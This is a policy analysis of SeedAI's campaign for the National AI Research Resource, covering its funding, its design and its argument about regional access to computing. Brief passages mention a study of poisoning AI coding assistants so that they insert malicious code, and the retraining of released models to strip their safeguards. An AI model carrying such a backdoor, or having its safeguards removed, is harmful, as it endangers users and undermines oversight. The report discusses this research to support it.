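# SeedAI's advocacy for the National AI Research Resource and broad access to computing power

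## What is the National AI Research Resource, and who is SeedAI?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared national supply of computing power, data, AI models, software and training for researchers and students in the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the country's basic research, has run it as a pilot since January 2024 and is now turning it into a lasting program. SeedAI is a Washington nonprofit that campaigns to give people and institutions outside the main technology centers the means to build and test AI. In Congress, it mainly advocates for the NAIRR, and in particular for the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would establish the resource in law.

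In this debate, "compute" means the processors and machine time needed to train, run and test AI models. The case for the NAIRR starts from the fact that a few companies have a great deal of compute and most researchers have very little.

### Why researchers lack compute

Training a large AI model is one long calculation spread over many specialized chips, which developers must own or rent. Developers now train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of words) for more than 100 days, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which Stanford HAI attributes to the largest cloud companies' data centers and steady demand for training and running the most advanced models. A university that buys a cluster with a research grant therefore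 holds a shrinking share of the total.

Companies working without academic partners made 87, or 91.6%, of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Academia made one, collaborations between the two made five, and two came from elsewhere. The list covers the whole world, not only the United States, and it isn't a census, because the research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, historical importance or high citation rates. The counts are consistent with a shortage of computing power at universities, but they measure only output and don't prove that a shortage is the cause. Universities also build few such models because companies pay better and employ more engineers, and because plenty of good academic work on AI doesn't aim to produce one.

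The fullest official account of the problem is *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), by the NAIRR Task Force, which Congress set up to design the resource. It describes access to compute and data as concentrated in large firms, well-resourced universities and national laboratories. So the divide exists within academia as well as between academia and industry, and a department at a rich university may have good access. The Task Force linked the divide to a "brain drain" of top researchers into a small set of corporations. It also noted that private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new AI companies fell. This is at best suggestive evidence that the divide hurts small firms, since investors can concentrate their money in fewer companies for many reasons.

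The Task Force wanted compute partly so that professors could build rivals to commercial models. It also expected wider access to help with auditing, testing and evaluating AI systems, with reducing bias, and with AI safety, all of which require compute.

### What the Task Force designed

The Task Force wanted the NAIRR to serve U.S.-based researchers, teachers and students at American universities and colleges, nonprofits, federal laboratories and agencies, and state, local and tribal agencies. Startups and small businesses could also use it, but the primary user groups included only those that already held a federal small-business research grant or something similar.

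The main feature for users is a single website, the portal. Suppose a biologist at a small state college wants to train a model on images of crop disease. She would sign in once, search a catalog of datasets, and apply for an allocation, a set amount of machine time. Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) describes two ways of getting one. A federal agency could award her a share of its own quota, or she could go through peer review, which would have one track for small startup projects and another for large ones. She would then submit her jobs through the portal, which would also track her usage. Training modules and support staff would help if she had never used a supercomputer.

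The Task Force proposed a federated infrastructure, in which computing and data sites would stay in place under their separate owners and users would reach them through one shared system. The sites would include university and government supercomputers, commercial clouds, and testbeds, where researchers can try out and evaluate AI systems in a controlled setting with compute, data and staff. The network would have an open zone for ordinary science and a secure zone, restricted to vetted researchers, for legally protected data such as medical records.

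An independent organization outside government, which the Task Force called the Operating Entity, would run all this. NSF, which a majority of the Task Force but not every member chose for the role, would fund and oversee it, and a committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy. The other agencies would pay for many of the computing sites. This gives more agencies a reason to care about the NAIRR, but also makes it dependent on several budgets.

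The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would buy the resources themselves in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years, to keep the equipment up to date. The Operating Entity would need another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation would cost $5 million a year. The estimate uses computing prices and numbers of AI researchers from before the boom that followed OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is a better guide to what researchers needed in 2022 than to what they need now.

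### From the 2020 law to a working pilot

Congress ordered the study in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. NSF and the White House science office launched the Task Force that June, with 12 members drawn equally from government, universities and private organizations. The Task Force held 11 public meetings, heard from 65 experts, asked the public for comments twice and published an interim report in May 2022. It released its final report on January 24, 2023, according to the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), and dissolved in April, as the law required.

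The Task Force told Congress that the NAIRR could start operating within 21 months if it had enough money, Federal News Network reported at the time. The $2.6 billion did not arrive. But the Task Force had also outlined a pilot that could begin sooner, while the full program was being set up. President Biden took up that option in October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110 on AI and told NSF to launch a pilot within 90 days. NSF did so in January 2024.

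NSF launched the pilot with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations, according to its launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. NSF described the pilot as a proof of concept that should attract the larger investment. Much of what it offered was, and still is, donated in kind. NSF's program page lists pledges of $30 million in support from the chipmaker NVIDIA, $24 million of it as time on its own cloud service, and $20 million from Microsoft in credits for its cloud. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer. Other gifts were much smaller, such as Anthropic's offer of access to its Claude models for 10 researchers working on climate change. These gifts got the pilot going quickly, but the donors decide how much to give and in which products, and a researcher can't plan a five-year project around them.

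President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but the pilot continued, and NSF now presents it as part of the new administration's AI Action Plan. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, Government Executive (2026) reported, but is instead becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. On September 1, 2026, NSF announced an operations center to run it. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the center, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports an award of $35 million over five years.

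That works out to $7 million a year. The Task Force had budgeted at least $55 million a year for the Operating Entity, whose job is close to the center's. The award pays for coordination, the portal, training and user support, but the computing still has to come from NSF's other programs, other agencies and donors.

In its September 2026 announcement, NSF counted more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private-sector partners since the pilot's launch. Its program page lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental partners. Bruch gives a slightly higher figure of about 900 users, but it includes teachers as well as research teams. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* also reports more than 6,000 students by the pilot's second anniversary, with users in all 50 states, Washington and Puerto Rico. These figures don't show how much computing time each project received or how many applicants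 received none, which one would want to know before judging how far the pilot has closed the gap.

The projects at least look like the kind of work the Task Force had in mind. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used the pilot's machines to test whether an attacker could train an AI coding assistant to insert malicious code into programs that otherwise look normal, and found that this was a real risk. Cornell researchers used a small startup allocation to build a simulated world in which AI models try to tie and untie knots. The models could untie simple knots but did worse as the knots grew more complex. Neither project needed nearly as much computing power as a leading commercial model.

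### SeedAI and its founder

Austin Carson launched SeedAI in October 2021, according to *Austin Carson*, his profile in TheBridge's directory of people who work in technology policy. In the talk *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, Carson likewise recalls that the group started a year before ChatGPT. People in Washington told him at the time that AI was too narrow a subject for a nonprofit.

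SeedAI is a 501(c)(3) organization, a charity exempt from US federal income tax. It can take tax-deductible gifts and lobby for legislation within limits, but it may not support candidates for office. Its mission, according to the formal statement on Charity Navigator's *Seedai Inc* page, is to lay the groundwork for "broad participation" in how the country develops and governs AI, by strengthening what each region can do for itself and by involving communities. In his 2023 *Written Comments* to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of closed meetings between senators and outside experts, Carson explained why he founded SeedAI. He expected AI to change a great deal and worried that a few people would collect the benefits, as he thought had happened with earlier technologies.

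Before SeedAI, Carson was legislative director to Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, and ran TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank. He then founded and led NVIDIA's government affairs office in Washington. According to the Wilson Center's *Austin Carson* page, he explained the company's work on AI and high-performance computing to policymakers there. His NVIDIA job is relevant when assessing SeedAI's arguments because the company would probably sell much of the hardware for a full-sized NAIRR. According to Stanford HAI, NVIDIA's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity.

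Carson's years as an aide show in his approach to passing laws. In his talk, he described a three-year effort to get the Defense Department to study what happens when several language models interact in a hostile setting. He targeted the annual defense bill because Congress has to pass it every year and can attach other measures to it. By the time the provision passed, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had already started its own program, which Carson counted as a success. This is his own account of his influence, and DARPA might have started the program without him.

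SeedAI was involved with the NAIRR early. While the Task Force was still working, SeedAI was starting AI Across America, a series of forums with the Congressional AI Caucus. In SeedAI's June 2022 response to the interim report, Carson backed the Task Force's direction and hoped the plan would become "something Congress can concretely authorize and fund". SeedAI later hosted a launch event for the final report.

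Congress authorizes a program by passing a law that creates it and sets out its purpose, but it must pass a separate law, an appropriation, to give the program money to spend. The Task Force asked for both in the first phase of its plan. It had a recent model in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which appropriated money for advanced computing hardware but only authorized spending to bring more people into science. The CREATE AI Act would authorize the NAIRR, but the $2.6 billion, or whatever the sum is now, would still need an appropriation.

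## What has SeedAI asked the government to build and pay for?

SeedAI made its main requests in June 2022, when it sent the Task Force suggestions on how to build the NAIRR, and in October 2023, when Carson told a group of senators how much to spend and how to pay for it. Between those dates, he described a layout with many local computing sites around a small center.

### Suggestions to the Task Force

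SeedAI's June 2022 response to the interim report is less than two pages long. Carson called its seven suggestions preliminary and gave no costs or deadlines for them.

He asked the Task Force to look quickly at interoperability, meaning how well separately owned systems work together, and to issue guidance so that related federal projects could join the NAIRR easily. An agency planning a new supercomputer could then choose logins and data formats that the NAIRR would accept, rather than pay to convert them later. Contracts can be as much of an obstacle as software. Internet2, a networking consortium of universities, told the Task Force that universities had objected to signing a new contract for a National Institutes of Health cloud computing program when they already had one with the same cloud company. The NAIRR Task Force's final report called for interoperability rules but left them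 to the Operating Entity, which the government might take a year to hire, so the rules would come later than the guidance SeedAI wanted.

Carson also wanted simpler connections between the NAIRR and other investments in innovation, such as private efforts, state and local programs, and NSF Engines, which are grants to regional coalitions that try to build up a local technology industry. For example, a coalition that won an Engines grant for farm robotics might receive computing time along with it. The Task Force would similarly have let federal agencies attach NAIRR credits to their own research grants, but this option didn't extend to state grants.

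SeedAI's most consequential suggestion was a streamlined way for nonprofits to get startups, especially underserved ones, onto the NAIRR. Because of the Task Force's grant requirement for small firms, a two-person company with no federal research grant had little chance of getting much computing time. Under SeedAI's proposal, a nonprofit such as a business incubator might vouch for the company and handle its application. This would have helped the firms Carson worries about, but the grant requirement is an easy way to check that a company does real research, and someone else would have had to do that checking. SeedAI might have become one of these go-betweens itself.

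Carson wanted the NAIRR to launch with useful resources and challenge sets, which typically combine a dataset, a defined problem and a way to score the answers. He also proposed contests and grants for technology to help run the NAIRR, which might include better software for dividing machine time among users. The Task Force instead budgeted $15 million a year for the Operating Entity's internal research and development. Contests bring in more people, but the operator still needs staff to maintain the winning technology. Carson also asked the NAIRR to involve diverse communities from the start. That request would have changed less, because the Task Force made such involvement one of the Operating Entity's main duties.

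Last, he suggested providing enough staff for both the NAIRR and the agencies supporting it. He pointed to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. The Task Force planned a federal office of 8 to 10 people, some of them on loan from other agencies, to oversee a program costing about $440 million a year. The Operating Entity would do the daily work and the office could grow, but those 8 to 10 people would still have to choose the Operating Entity, supervise it and help select at least 18 providers of computing, data and other services.

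Several of these ideas appear in some form in the final report. That isn't good evidence of SeedAI's influence, since anyone with experience of shared computing might recommend most of them.

### The $2.6 billion request

The Senate held its second AI Insight Forum on October 24, 2023, according to *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation* (2023), a statement from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. In his written comments for the forum, Carson supported the Task Force's full $2.6 billion over six years. He wanted Congress to provide all of it upfront and outside the normal appropriations process, as it had done for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act. His request was modest by the meeting's standards. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ended the forum by calling $32 billion the minimum for federal investment in AI, as the law firm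 DLA Piper reported in *AI experts, Schumer call for “robust, sustained federal investment” in artificial intelligence* (2023).

The Task Force had instead wanted each participating agency to request its share of the money in its annual budget. A NAIRR funded that way could lose funding in any year, which would hurt it more than most programs because the plan relied on buying new resources every two years. If Congress skipped one round, about a third of the planned capacity would be missing. Upfront funding removes that risk and lets the operator sign longer contracts. But Congress gives up its yearly chance to change the plan, in a field where a six-year budget goes out of date quickly.

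Carson thought the $2.6 billion budget would probably understate the final need, because generative AI was developing so fast and venture capital was pouring into AI. The Task Force's method supports his view. It started from one agency's spending on advanced computing between fiscal 2016 and 2021, about $53 million per 1,000 users, and then allowed for growth. It used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released three years before Carson wrote to the senators, in 2020, as its measure of a large project. At full capacity, the NAIRR would have let up to 120 teams a year work at that scale, alongside 75,000 ordinary users.

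He also argued that a complete NAIRR would probably match the CHIPS Act's economic and national security benefits "dollar for dollar". He gave no calculation, and nobody could have made a good one in 2023. The act was little more than a year old and chip factories take years to build, so most of its benefits were still forecasts. The benefits of computing time are also harder to count than the chips and jobs a factory produces. They include papers, trained students and perhaps some new companies, often years later and in places that are hard to trace back to it.

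Testing Carson's claim would also require knowing how much of the research would have happened anyway. The Task Force wanted an outside evaluator to compare the NAIRR's results with what would have happened without it, and suggested using data on publications, patents and economic impact. Without such a study, the claim is a guess. It is also stronger than he needs, since the NAIRR is worth building if its benefits exceed its cost, even if chip subsidies do better.

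The NAIRR's $2.6 billion budget over six years averages about $433 million a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, about 1,700 times as much, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Their spending has nearly tripled in two years, as Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, so the gap is far wider than when Carson made his request.

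This doesn't measure what researchers need. The companies build data centers largely to serve paying customers, and their capital spending includes things unrelated to AI. The NAIRR's budget covers running costs as well as equipment. The Task Force expected a typical large provider to spend about 45% of its award on equipment and the rest on operating it, which would leave roughly $1 billion for equipment over the six years.

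The plan is better compared with what researchers have actually received. The Task Force's target at full capacity was 140 million to 180 million hours on machines with four AI chips each. If that is a yearly figure, it would take about 64,000 to 82,000 chips running continuously. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, calculated that the pilot provided the equivalent of about 5,000 of NVIDIA's powerful H100 chips, and judged this probably too little for the country's researchers. An H100 is two or three times as fast as the chips that were common when the Task Force made its plan, so the pilot had perhaps a fifth of the planned capacity. By that standard, $2.6 billion would have made a large difference to researchers, even though it is tiny next to what the companies spend.

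### Uses in AI safety

Carson told the senators that the NAIRR could also support research on AI safety and regulation. He gave each proposal only a sentence or two and did not say who would run it.

One was structured access, which means letting researchers study a model under set conditions without giving them a copy. A company might let approved researchers run thousands of tests on its model, or examine its internal calculations, on machines that the NAIRR controls. OpenAI and Anthropic are already partners in the pilot, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. But researchers studying why a model fails often need more access than customers get.

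Carson also suggested that the NAIRR could help government agencies, research institutions and AI companies share information in confidence. If one developer found a trick that defeats its model's safeguards, it could warn the others without publishing the trick. Companies would probably want legal assurances first, for instance that a regulator couldn't use their disclosures against them, but Carson didn't propose any.

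Carson's most distinctive suggestion was that the NAIRR could be a "semi-public environment" for studying models whose weights would do more harm than good if released. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. A developer that publishes weights can't take them back, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, which is one form of what Carson called adversarial fine-tuning. In the NAIRR, vetted researchers could try to remove the safeguards and look for defenses while the weights stayed off the open internet.

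This is a sensible compromise between full release and secrecy, but someone would have to decide which models are too risky to publish, and a store of such models would attract thieves. According to NSF, the Department of Energy leads the pilot's secure track with the National Institutes of Health. But the Task Force designed its secure zone to protect sensitive data, and guarding a dangerous model against a well-funded attacker is harder.

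Carson expected outside auditors to do much of the work of understanding advanced AI. He wanted one place to collect their findings, developers' disclosures and the results of government inquiries. He also imagined a new body, a "National AI Advisory Committee 2.0", that would include more people from local communities and connect this research to rule-making. The Task Force aimed more narrowly to support research on auditing, and it didn't intend the testbeds for validating commercial products. An auditor could probably use the NAIRR to develop a new test, but not to certify a company's model.

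A small NAIRR is better suited to these uses than to training large models, because testing or lightly retraining a finished model takes far less computing than creating one. The pilot has already supported such work, including the Louisiana study of AI coding assistants. Access to the most advanced models is harder to get because companies would have to grant it, and spending $2.6 billion on computing doesn't require them to do so.

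### Many local sites around a small center

In the talk *Building AI Across America* (2022), Carson said he wanted to build testbeds around the country, partly through programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, and connect them. Together they would supply most of the computing, so the central part of the system could be smaller. The machines, data and staff each site needed to test a language model in a realistic setting would also be useful to local companies and colleges that want to build something with it.

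The aim was partly political, because Carson wanted to avoid another fight like the one over JEDI, the Pentagon's plan to buy up to $10 billion of cloud computing from a single company. Amazon sued after Microsoft won the contract, and the Pentagon canceled it in 2021. With many smaller sites, losing bidders would have less to fight over, and more members of Congress would have a project to defend. Carson acknowledged that people he respected disagreed with parts of this.

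Twenty small sites can't easily replace one large one, because the chips that train a large model exchange data constantly and need to sit close together on a fast network. The Task Force, which also planned a federated system, wanted at least one machine that could train a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Local testbeds are fine for evaluation, teaching and modest projects. Carson was also counting on science programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, most of which still needed Congress to appropriate money.

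A year before Carson's talk, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which both study the social effects of technology, advised the Task Force not to build shared infrastructure at all. In a joint response to its first request for comments, they argued that nobody independent of the large technology companies could build and maintain enough computing in the short or medium term, so the NAIRR would have to license it from those companies. They said public money would then expand the companies' infrastructure, researchers would depend on their tools, and the government would find it harder to hold them in check. As evidence they quoted John Etchemendy of Stanford HAI, a leading supporter of the NAIRR, who had said that a new supercomputer center would be "obsolete within a few years" and that commercial cloud providers were the ones innovating.

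In his talk, Carson mentioned a similar objection from critics who thought a large company would inevitably capture the NAIRR. He responded that people need somewhere to test AI in the settings where they will use it, because its risks depend so much on context. This is a good reason to build a place for testing, but it doesn't settle who would control it.

His layout is a better reply. If many universities, laboratories and public bodies own the sites, no single cloud company runs the NAIRR, and the government can drop one supplier without shutting down the rest. The Task Force's plan offered similar protection by capping each provider's award at $200 million, or about 9% of the money for resources. AI Now and Data & Society were also too pessimistic about what public institutions can build. Nagar and Eaves describe EuroHPC, through which European countries share public supercomputers, though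 its budget of about €7 billion for 2021 through 2027 is well over twice what Carson requested. In the United States, the two centers that now run the NAIRR's operations belong to public universities, according to NSF.

The objection is stronger against the pilot, which relies on NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon and Google for part of its computing. Much of this is donated, so the pilot transfers less public money to the companies than the critics feared, but researchers still build their work around the donors' products. A full NAIRR would also have paid cloud companies directly, since the Task Force wanted the Operating Entity to negotiate at least one discounted commercial cloud contract. Local sites still have to buy chips, most likely from NVIDIA, Carson's former employer, so his layout could make the NAIRR depend less on Amazon and Microsoft but more on NVIDIA.

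SeedAI has since documented part of this problem. In January 2026 it held a workshop for about 100 experts with funding from NSF and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. According to SeedAI's *AI-Ready America*, participants described technology companies that gave institutions equipment or tools on the condition that they not work with competitors. SeedAI recommends rules to prevent dependence on one vendor. It also recommends new regional "compute commons" based in public universities, community colleges and similar institutions, with federal seed money that states and localities would match. The commons plan is close to Carson's 2022 layout but clearer about who would host the machines.

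NSF is moving in the same direction with a plan for up to 10 state or regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which it encourages to link to the NAIRR. Each hub will also work with regional industry, so it matters whether those partnerships come with exclusivity conditions like those SeedAI's participants described.

AI Now and Data & Society had a deeper objection, which rearranging the sites would not resolve. They thought the Task Force defined AI research too narrowly, around large models and the computing they require, and they wanted public money to fund the study of AI's harms and efforts to give the public more control over AI. Someone who shares this view would oppose a NAIRR built mainly for computing, whoever owned the machines. Carson's plans for outside auditors partly address the objection, because they would use public resources to check the companies' models as well as to build new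 ones.

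## Why does SeedAI argue from geography, and does the argument hold?

Carson's plan for many local sites rests on a wider argument about where people build AI and who misses out. His Senate comments, talks and interviews together make roughly this case:

1. A handful of companies, mostly in Silicon Valley, employ much of the AI talent, and many capable people elsewhere lack the computing power and data to try out their ideas.
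2. Those people can't build AI for their own communities' needs, and they have little say in how others build it.
3. Shared computing, data and training, adapted to each community, would let them do both.
4. The country would then produce more inventions, which would help it compete with China, and write better AI policy, because more people would have tried AI where they live and work.

The claim about having a say covers more than biased software. In his 2022 talk, Carson said he hadn't considered perhaps 20% to 40% of the concerns that people had raised with him. He made a similar point about inventions in *No, Your Computer Isn't Listening to You*, an interview on the podcast Tech'ed Up from the same year. He said there is only so much that he or anyone he has met at a technology company can think of.

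### The University of Florida project

Carson took the idea from a project he worked on at NVIDIA. NVIDIA co-founder Chris Malachowsky wanted to give money to the University of Florida, where he had studied. He and the company donated $70 million or $100 million, as Carson recalled on Tech'ed Up, and the state and the university also invested heavily. The plan combined a computer powerful enough for advanced AI research with new researchers, teachers and courses. The university already had a lot of health data and the legal agreements to use it securely. It also worked with nearby colleges that did less research, including minority-serving institutions, to spread the teaching.

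Carson wanted to make this a national policy priority, but found that hard at a company with many interests to balance, so he left in late 2021. The name SeedAI comes from this plan, in which the "seed" is computing, data, teachers and partnerships. Each community would adapt the same parts to its own strengths and worries.

The project has clearly changed the university. NVIDIA counts more than 300 AI-focused faculty, AI teaching in all 16 colleges and more than $511 million in AI research awards since 2017. But the award total starts three years before the 2020 partnership, so it doesn't show how much the partnership added. None of these figures measures what happened in the surrounding communities, which is what the regional argument is about.

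Florida is also an unusual model because it had a big research university, a willing state government and a very rich alumnus. Carson joked in the interview about all the people who then asked NVIDIA for a gigantic free computer. Other universities can copy the courses, but most will have to find the money elsewhere.

### AI Across America

In 2022, SeedAI and the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of House members who study AI, planned forums around the country where local people, experts and companies would work out what each place needed.

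The first took place at Stanford on June 2, 2022. TheBridge lists five topics for its off-the-record sessions: equity in AI, how communities and startups can support each other, what communities need to build AI, the people and tools needed to test it, and its use in the public sector. Guests came from groups such as Black in AI and from many companies, including Google, Meta, Palantir and NVIDIA. Carson described the meeting as a look at what the technology industry had done about its known problems and where it had gone wrong.

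The next forum, on Chicago's South Side, began with questions to residents about what they had experienced, what was already working, and which assumptions of well-meaning outsiders were wrong. Carson's example of an easy win from such groundwork was pairing Shell, which had a project on predicting equipment failures, with community college students doing the same work. This pairing is useful, but it doesn't require a national computing program.

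The Houston forum concentrated on jobs and on winning money from the CHIPS and Science Act. Carson and Representative Michael McCaul, his former boss, explained the choice of city in an op-ed for the local news site InnovationMap. Houston's tech workforce had grown 10.6% between 2020 and 2021, while the traditional hubs were losing people. That made Houston a promising place for investment but an odd example of a city that had missed out on the industry's growth. Carson told the Senate that the first year's series also included a forum in Washington, but he gave no details.

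SeedAI had already commissioned a survey to show that the public wanted something like this. Morning Consult, a polling company, interviewed 2,200 adults between October 2 and 5, 2021. *Survey shows strong, bipartisan support for community-level AI education*, a post by aiEDU, a nonprofit that promotes AI education, reports that 74% supported investment in AI education and that support was strong in every party, age group and income level. It also reports that 76% thought it important for the world to see the United States as a leader in AI education. Among both millennials and Generation X, 74% said they would be at least slightly more interested in learning about AI if they could do it in their own community.

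This only weakly supports Carson's argument. The figures concern education, not computing power, and "at least slightly" is a low bar. Three quarters of the same two generations also said they would be more interested if AI helped them with everyday tasks, so a nearby class seems no more attractive than a useful one. Carson drew a stronger conclusion from the survey in the Congressional AI Caucus announcement of the forums, where he said, without giving percentages, that Americans of all political stripes wanted the federal government to diversify the AI workforce and bring AI research and training to their communities.

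People may also want the training nearby but not the hardware. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of American adults oppose new data centers in their area, up 12 percentage points from a survey in February and March. Most opponents are probably thinking of huge commercial sites, and a university cluster is much smaller, but SeedAI can no longer assume that a community will welcome the hardware.

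### A site in every district

The regional argument is also a way to get a bill through Congress. In his 2022 talk, Carson advised people who work on policy to think about what congressional aides want for the district, for their boss and for their own careers. He told them to find and involve constituents who were already doing the kind of work the member cared about. With local testbeds, he said, "we're gonna be able to put one of these things in Alabama", which gives an Alabama member a reason to support the whole system.

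AI Across America followed his advice. The Houston op-ed mentions that the city is near McCaul's district, and McCaul was a vice chair of the caucus. Anna Eshoo, the other vice chair and a California Democrat, took part in the Stanford forum.

Carson said he wasn't being sly about this, because he thinks a national system fails at its purpose unless it has a substantial tie to everybody. The method also suits the NAIRR, which needs defenders whenever Congress sets its budget. But a site wins a member's vote whether or not it is a good location. If Congress chose locations to please powerful members, the places with the least AI activity could still miss out, and the country would have paid extra to spread the machines around.

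### From equity to faster science

Early on, SeedAI spoke largely about fairness. *Inkling obo SeedAI*, its profile for the 2023 SXSW festival, says the group aims to "address inequity in access to technology, funding, and education". In his Senate comments that year, Carson described bringing students from community colleges and historically Black colleges to test AI models at the DEF CON hacker conference. He also planned an event in Greenwood, a historic Black neighborhood of Tulsa, on uses of AI in Black life.

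By 2025 SeedAI was also supporting the American Science Acceleration Project, a campaign to make American science ten times faster by 2030. Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds introduced it in March 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *CRA Endorses the American Science Acceleration Project* (2025). The campaign page, the Office of Senator Heinrich's *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, calls for the world's largest supply of advanced computing for American researchers, along with more scientific data, better AI tools, more collaboration and quicker regulation. It lists SeedAI among dozens of endorsers, including the University of Florida and Black Tech Street, SeedAI's partner in Tulsa. The page touches on geography mainly in a line about "immense, untapped brilliance across our nation".

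Competition was part of SeedAI's argument from the start, so it did not replace fairness when the politics changed. The Congressional AI Caucus launched the forums by arguing that the country had to be competitive across its own territory before it could compete abroad. In their Houston op-ed, Carson and McCaul warned that China had a far larger population and could spend faster. The regional theme also continued in 2025. The notes to Carson and Swarztrauber (2025), in *AI for Science and Discovery, w/Austin Carson*, a podcast about the acceleration project, include the question of whether its benefits will reach beyond "elite coastal institutions". The emphasis did shift from fairness toward competition, but the senators, rather than SeedAI, wrote the campaign's text.

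Still, the new emphasis on speed makes the regional argument harder to defend. Giving computing power to people who have none makes obvious sense if the goal is fairness, but if the goal is speed, the government might do better to give more to laboratories that already have excellent researchers. Carson then has to show that there are many talented people elsewhere and that a lack of resources holds them back.

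Speed may also help some scientists much more than others. In *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project Request for Information*, Singh and Metcalf (2025) drew on their research in laboratories to argue that the gains from AI are neither neutral nor uniform, and that adopting AI creates new forms of dependence.

### How concentrated are talent and computing power?

Carson is right that AI work clusters in a few places. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* (2024) finds that AI activity, from patents to job postings, is heavily concentrated in a few major technology hubs. Frazier's *Your Town Needs AI Experts, Not Just More GPUs* (2025) cites research led by Jennifer Hunt, a former chief economist of the Labor Department, which found that growth in AI-related jobs was 17% lower in communities more than 125 miles from an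 AI "hotspot". Distance may not be the whole cause, since remote places also tend to have different industries and fewer graduates.

The main divide in computing power is between companies and everyone else, rather than between regions. According to Brookings, even top universities were struggling to keep up in 2024. A professor in San Francisco may therefore be nearly as short of chips as one in Alabama, even though the San Francisco professor has many more experts, employers and investors nearby.

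A shortage of computing power stops some people outside the hubs from building things. Hongbo Zhang at Middle Tennessee State University is developing humanoid robots for farm work, using a dataset made from about 12,000 videos. He needed more computing power than his campus had, and the NAIRR pilot gave him time at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center (GovTech, *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*, 2025).

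But plenty of useful local projects don't need a supercomputer. A small business can now pay for a commercial model and have it write much of the software. Carson anticipated this in 2022, when he talked about tools that would let people build with AI without writing code. Public computing power matters more for people who want to retrain a model, study how it works or keep sensitive data off a company's servers. That group is important but much smaller than everyone outside Silicon Valley.

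Having a computer also doesn't give people much say over the models that big companies build. Testing those models, as the students did at DEF CON, is a more direct way to influence them and doesn't require much local hardware.

### Do people need the machines nearby?

Zhang's project also provides the best argument against building many local sites. He works in Tennessee and uses machines in Pennsylvania, and the location of the chips makes little difference to a training run. Even the Florida project relies partly on remote access, since the university's computer serves public universities across the state.

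Carson gives the same reason he gave for his testbeds, that people need to try out AI where they will use it. A hospital might let researchers test a diagnostic model on site but refuse to send patient records across the country.

The need for local staff may be the best reason to argue from geography. Sandra Gesing, who heads an association of research software engineers, told GovTech that researchers often don't know which of the pilot's resources to try first. Preston Smith, who runs Purdue University's computing center, distinguished experienced users of supercomputers from scientists who are just learning to apply AI. The second group could use nearby staff who can answer questions. The argument from geography is therefore fairly strong for people and data but weak for chips, which cost the most.

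### Who gets the computing time?

A shared national resource could also serve mainly the universities that need it least. The pilot received more than 150 proposals in its first round and could support only 35. Brookings found that a considerable share of the awards went to large research universities. It blamed a tight deadline and a first-come, first-served approach, which favored places with staff who could write a proposal quickly. Brookings gives no breakdown by state or type of institution. NSF's statement that the pilot has users in all 50 states doesn't show how access is distributed either, because a state with one user counts the same as a state with a hundred.

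NSF did want to reach other places. In NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*, NSF official Katie Antypas named smaller institutions, rural institutions and those serving underrepresented groups as key communities for the program. NSF has since funded some outreach, including one sensible but very small project. The award record, NSF's *Conference*, describes $300,000 for the University of Hawaii at Hilo and its partners to help faculty at minority-serving institutions teach AI and use the pilot, partly through online roundtables.

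Brookings proposed reserving computing time for smaller institutions that need longer to apply, and giving every applicant a minimum amount if possible. It also wanted the pilot to favor partnerships between richer and poorer universities. SeedAI's proposal to let nonprofits bring startups onto the NAIRR would help in a similar way. Neither solves the basic problem that reserving time for newcomers leaves less for applicants who could use it immediately.

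### Will it create firms and jobs?

Computing power alone probably won't do much for a local economy. Even NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, writes that AI infrastructure alone is not enough. Brookings points out that many less wealthy universities are short of researchers and technical support staff, which more chips can't fix. Frazier thinks the greater need is for people who know how to use AI, and proposes sending experts to underserved areas, much as agricultural extension programs took new farming methods to rural communities.

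Carson agrees, and has always asked for teachers, data and partnerships as well. The objection is stronger against a NAIRR that provides only computing time than against his whole plan. But that plan is harder to carry out, and a region could do all of it and still lose its best graduates to better-paid jobs in San Francisco.

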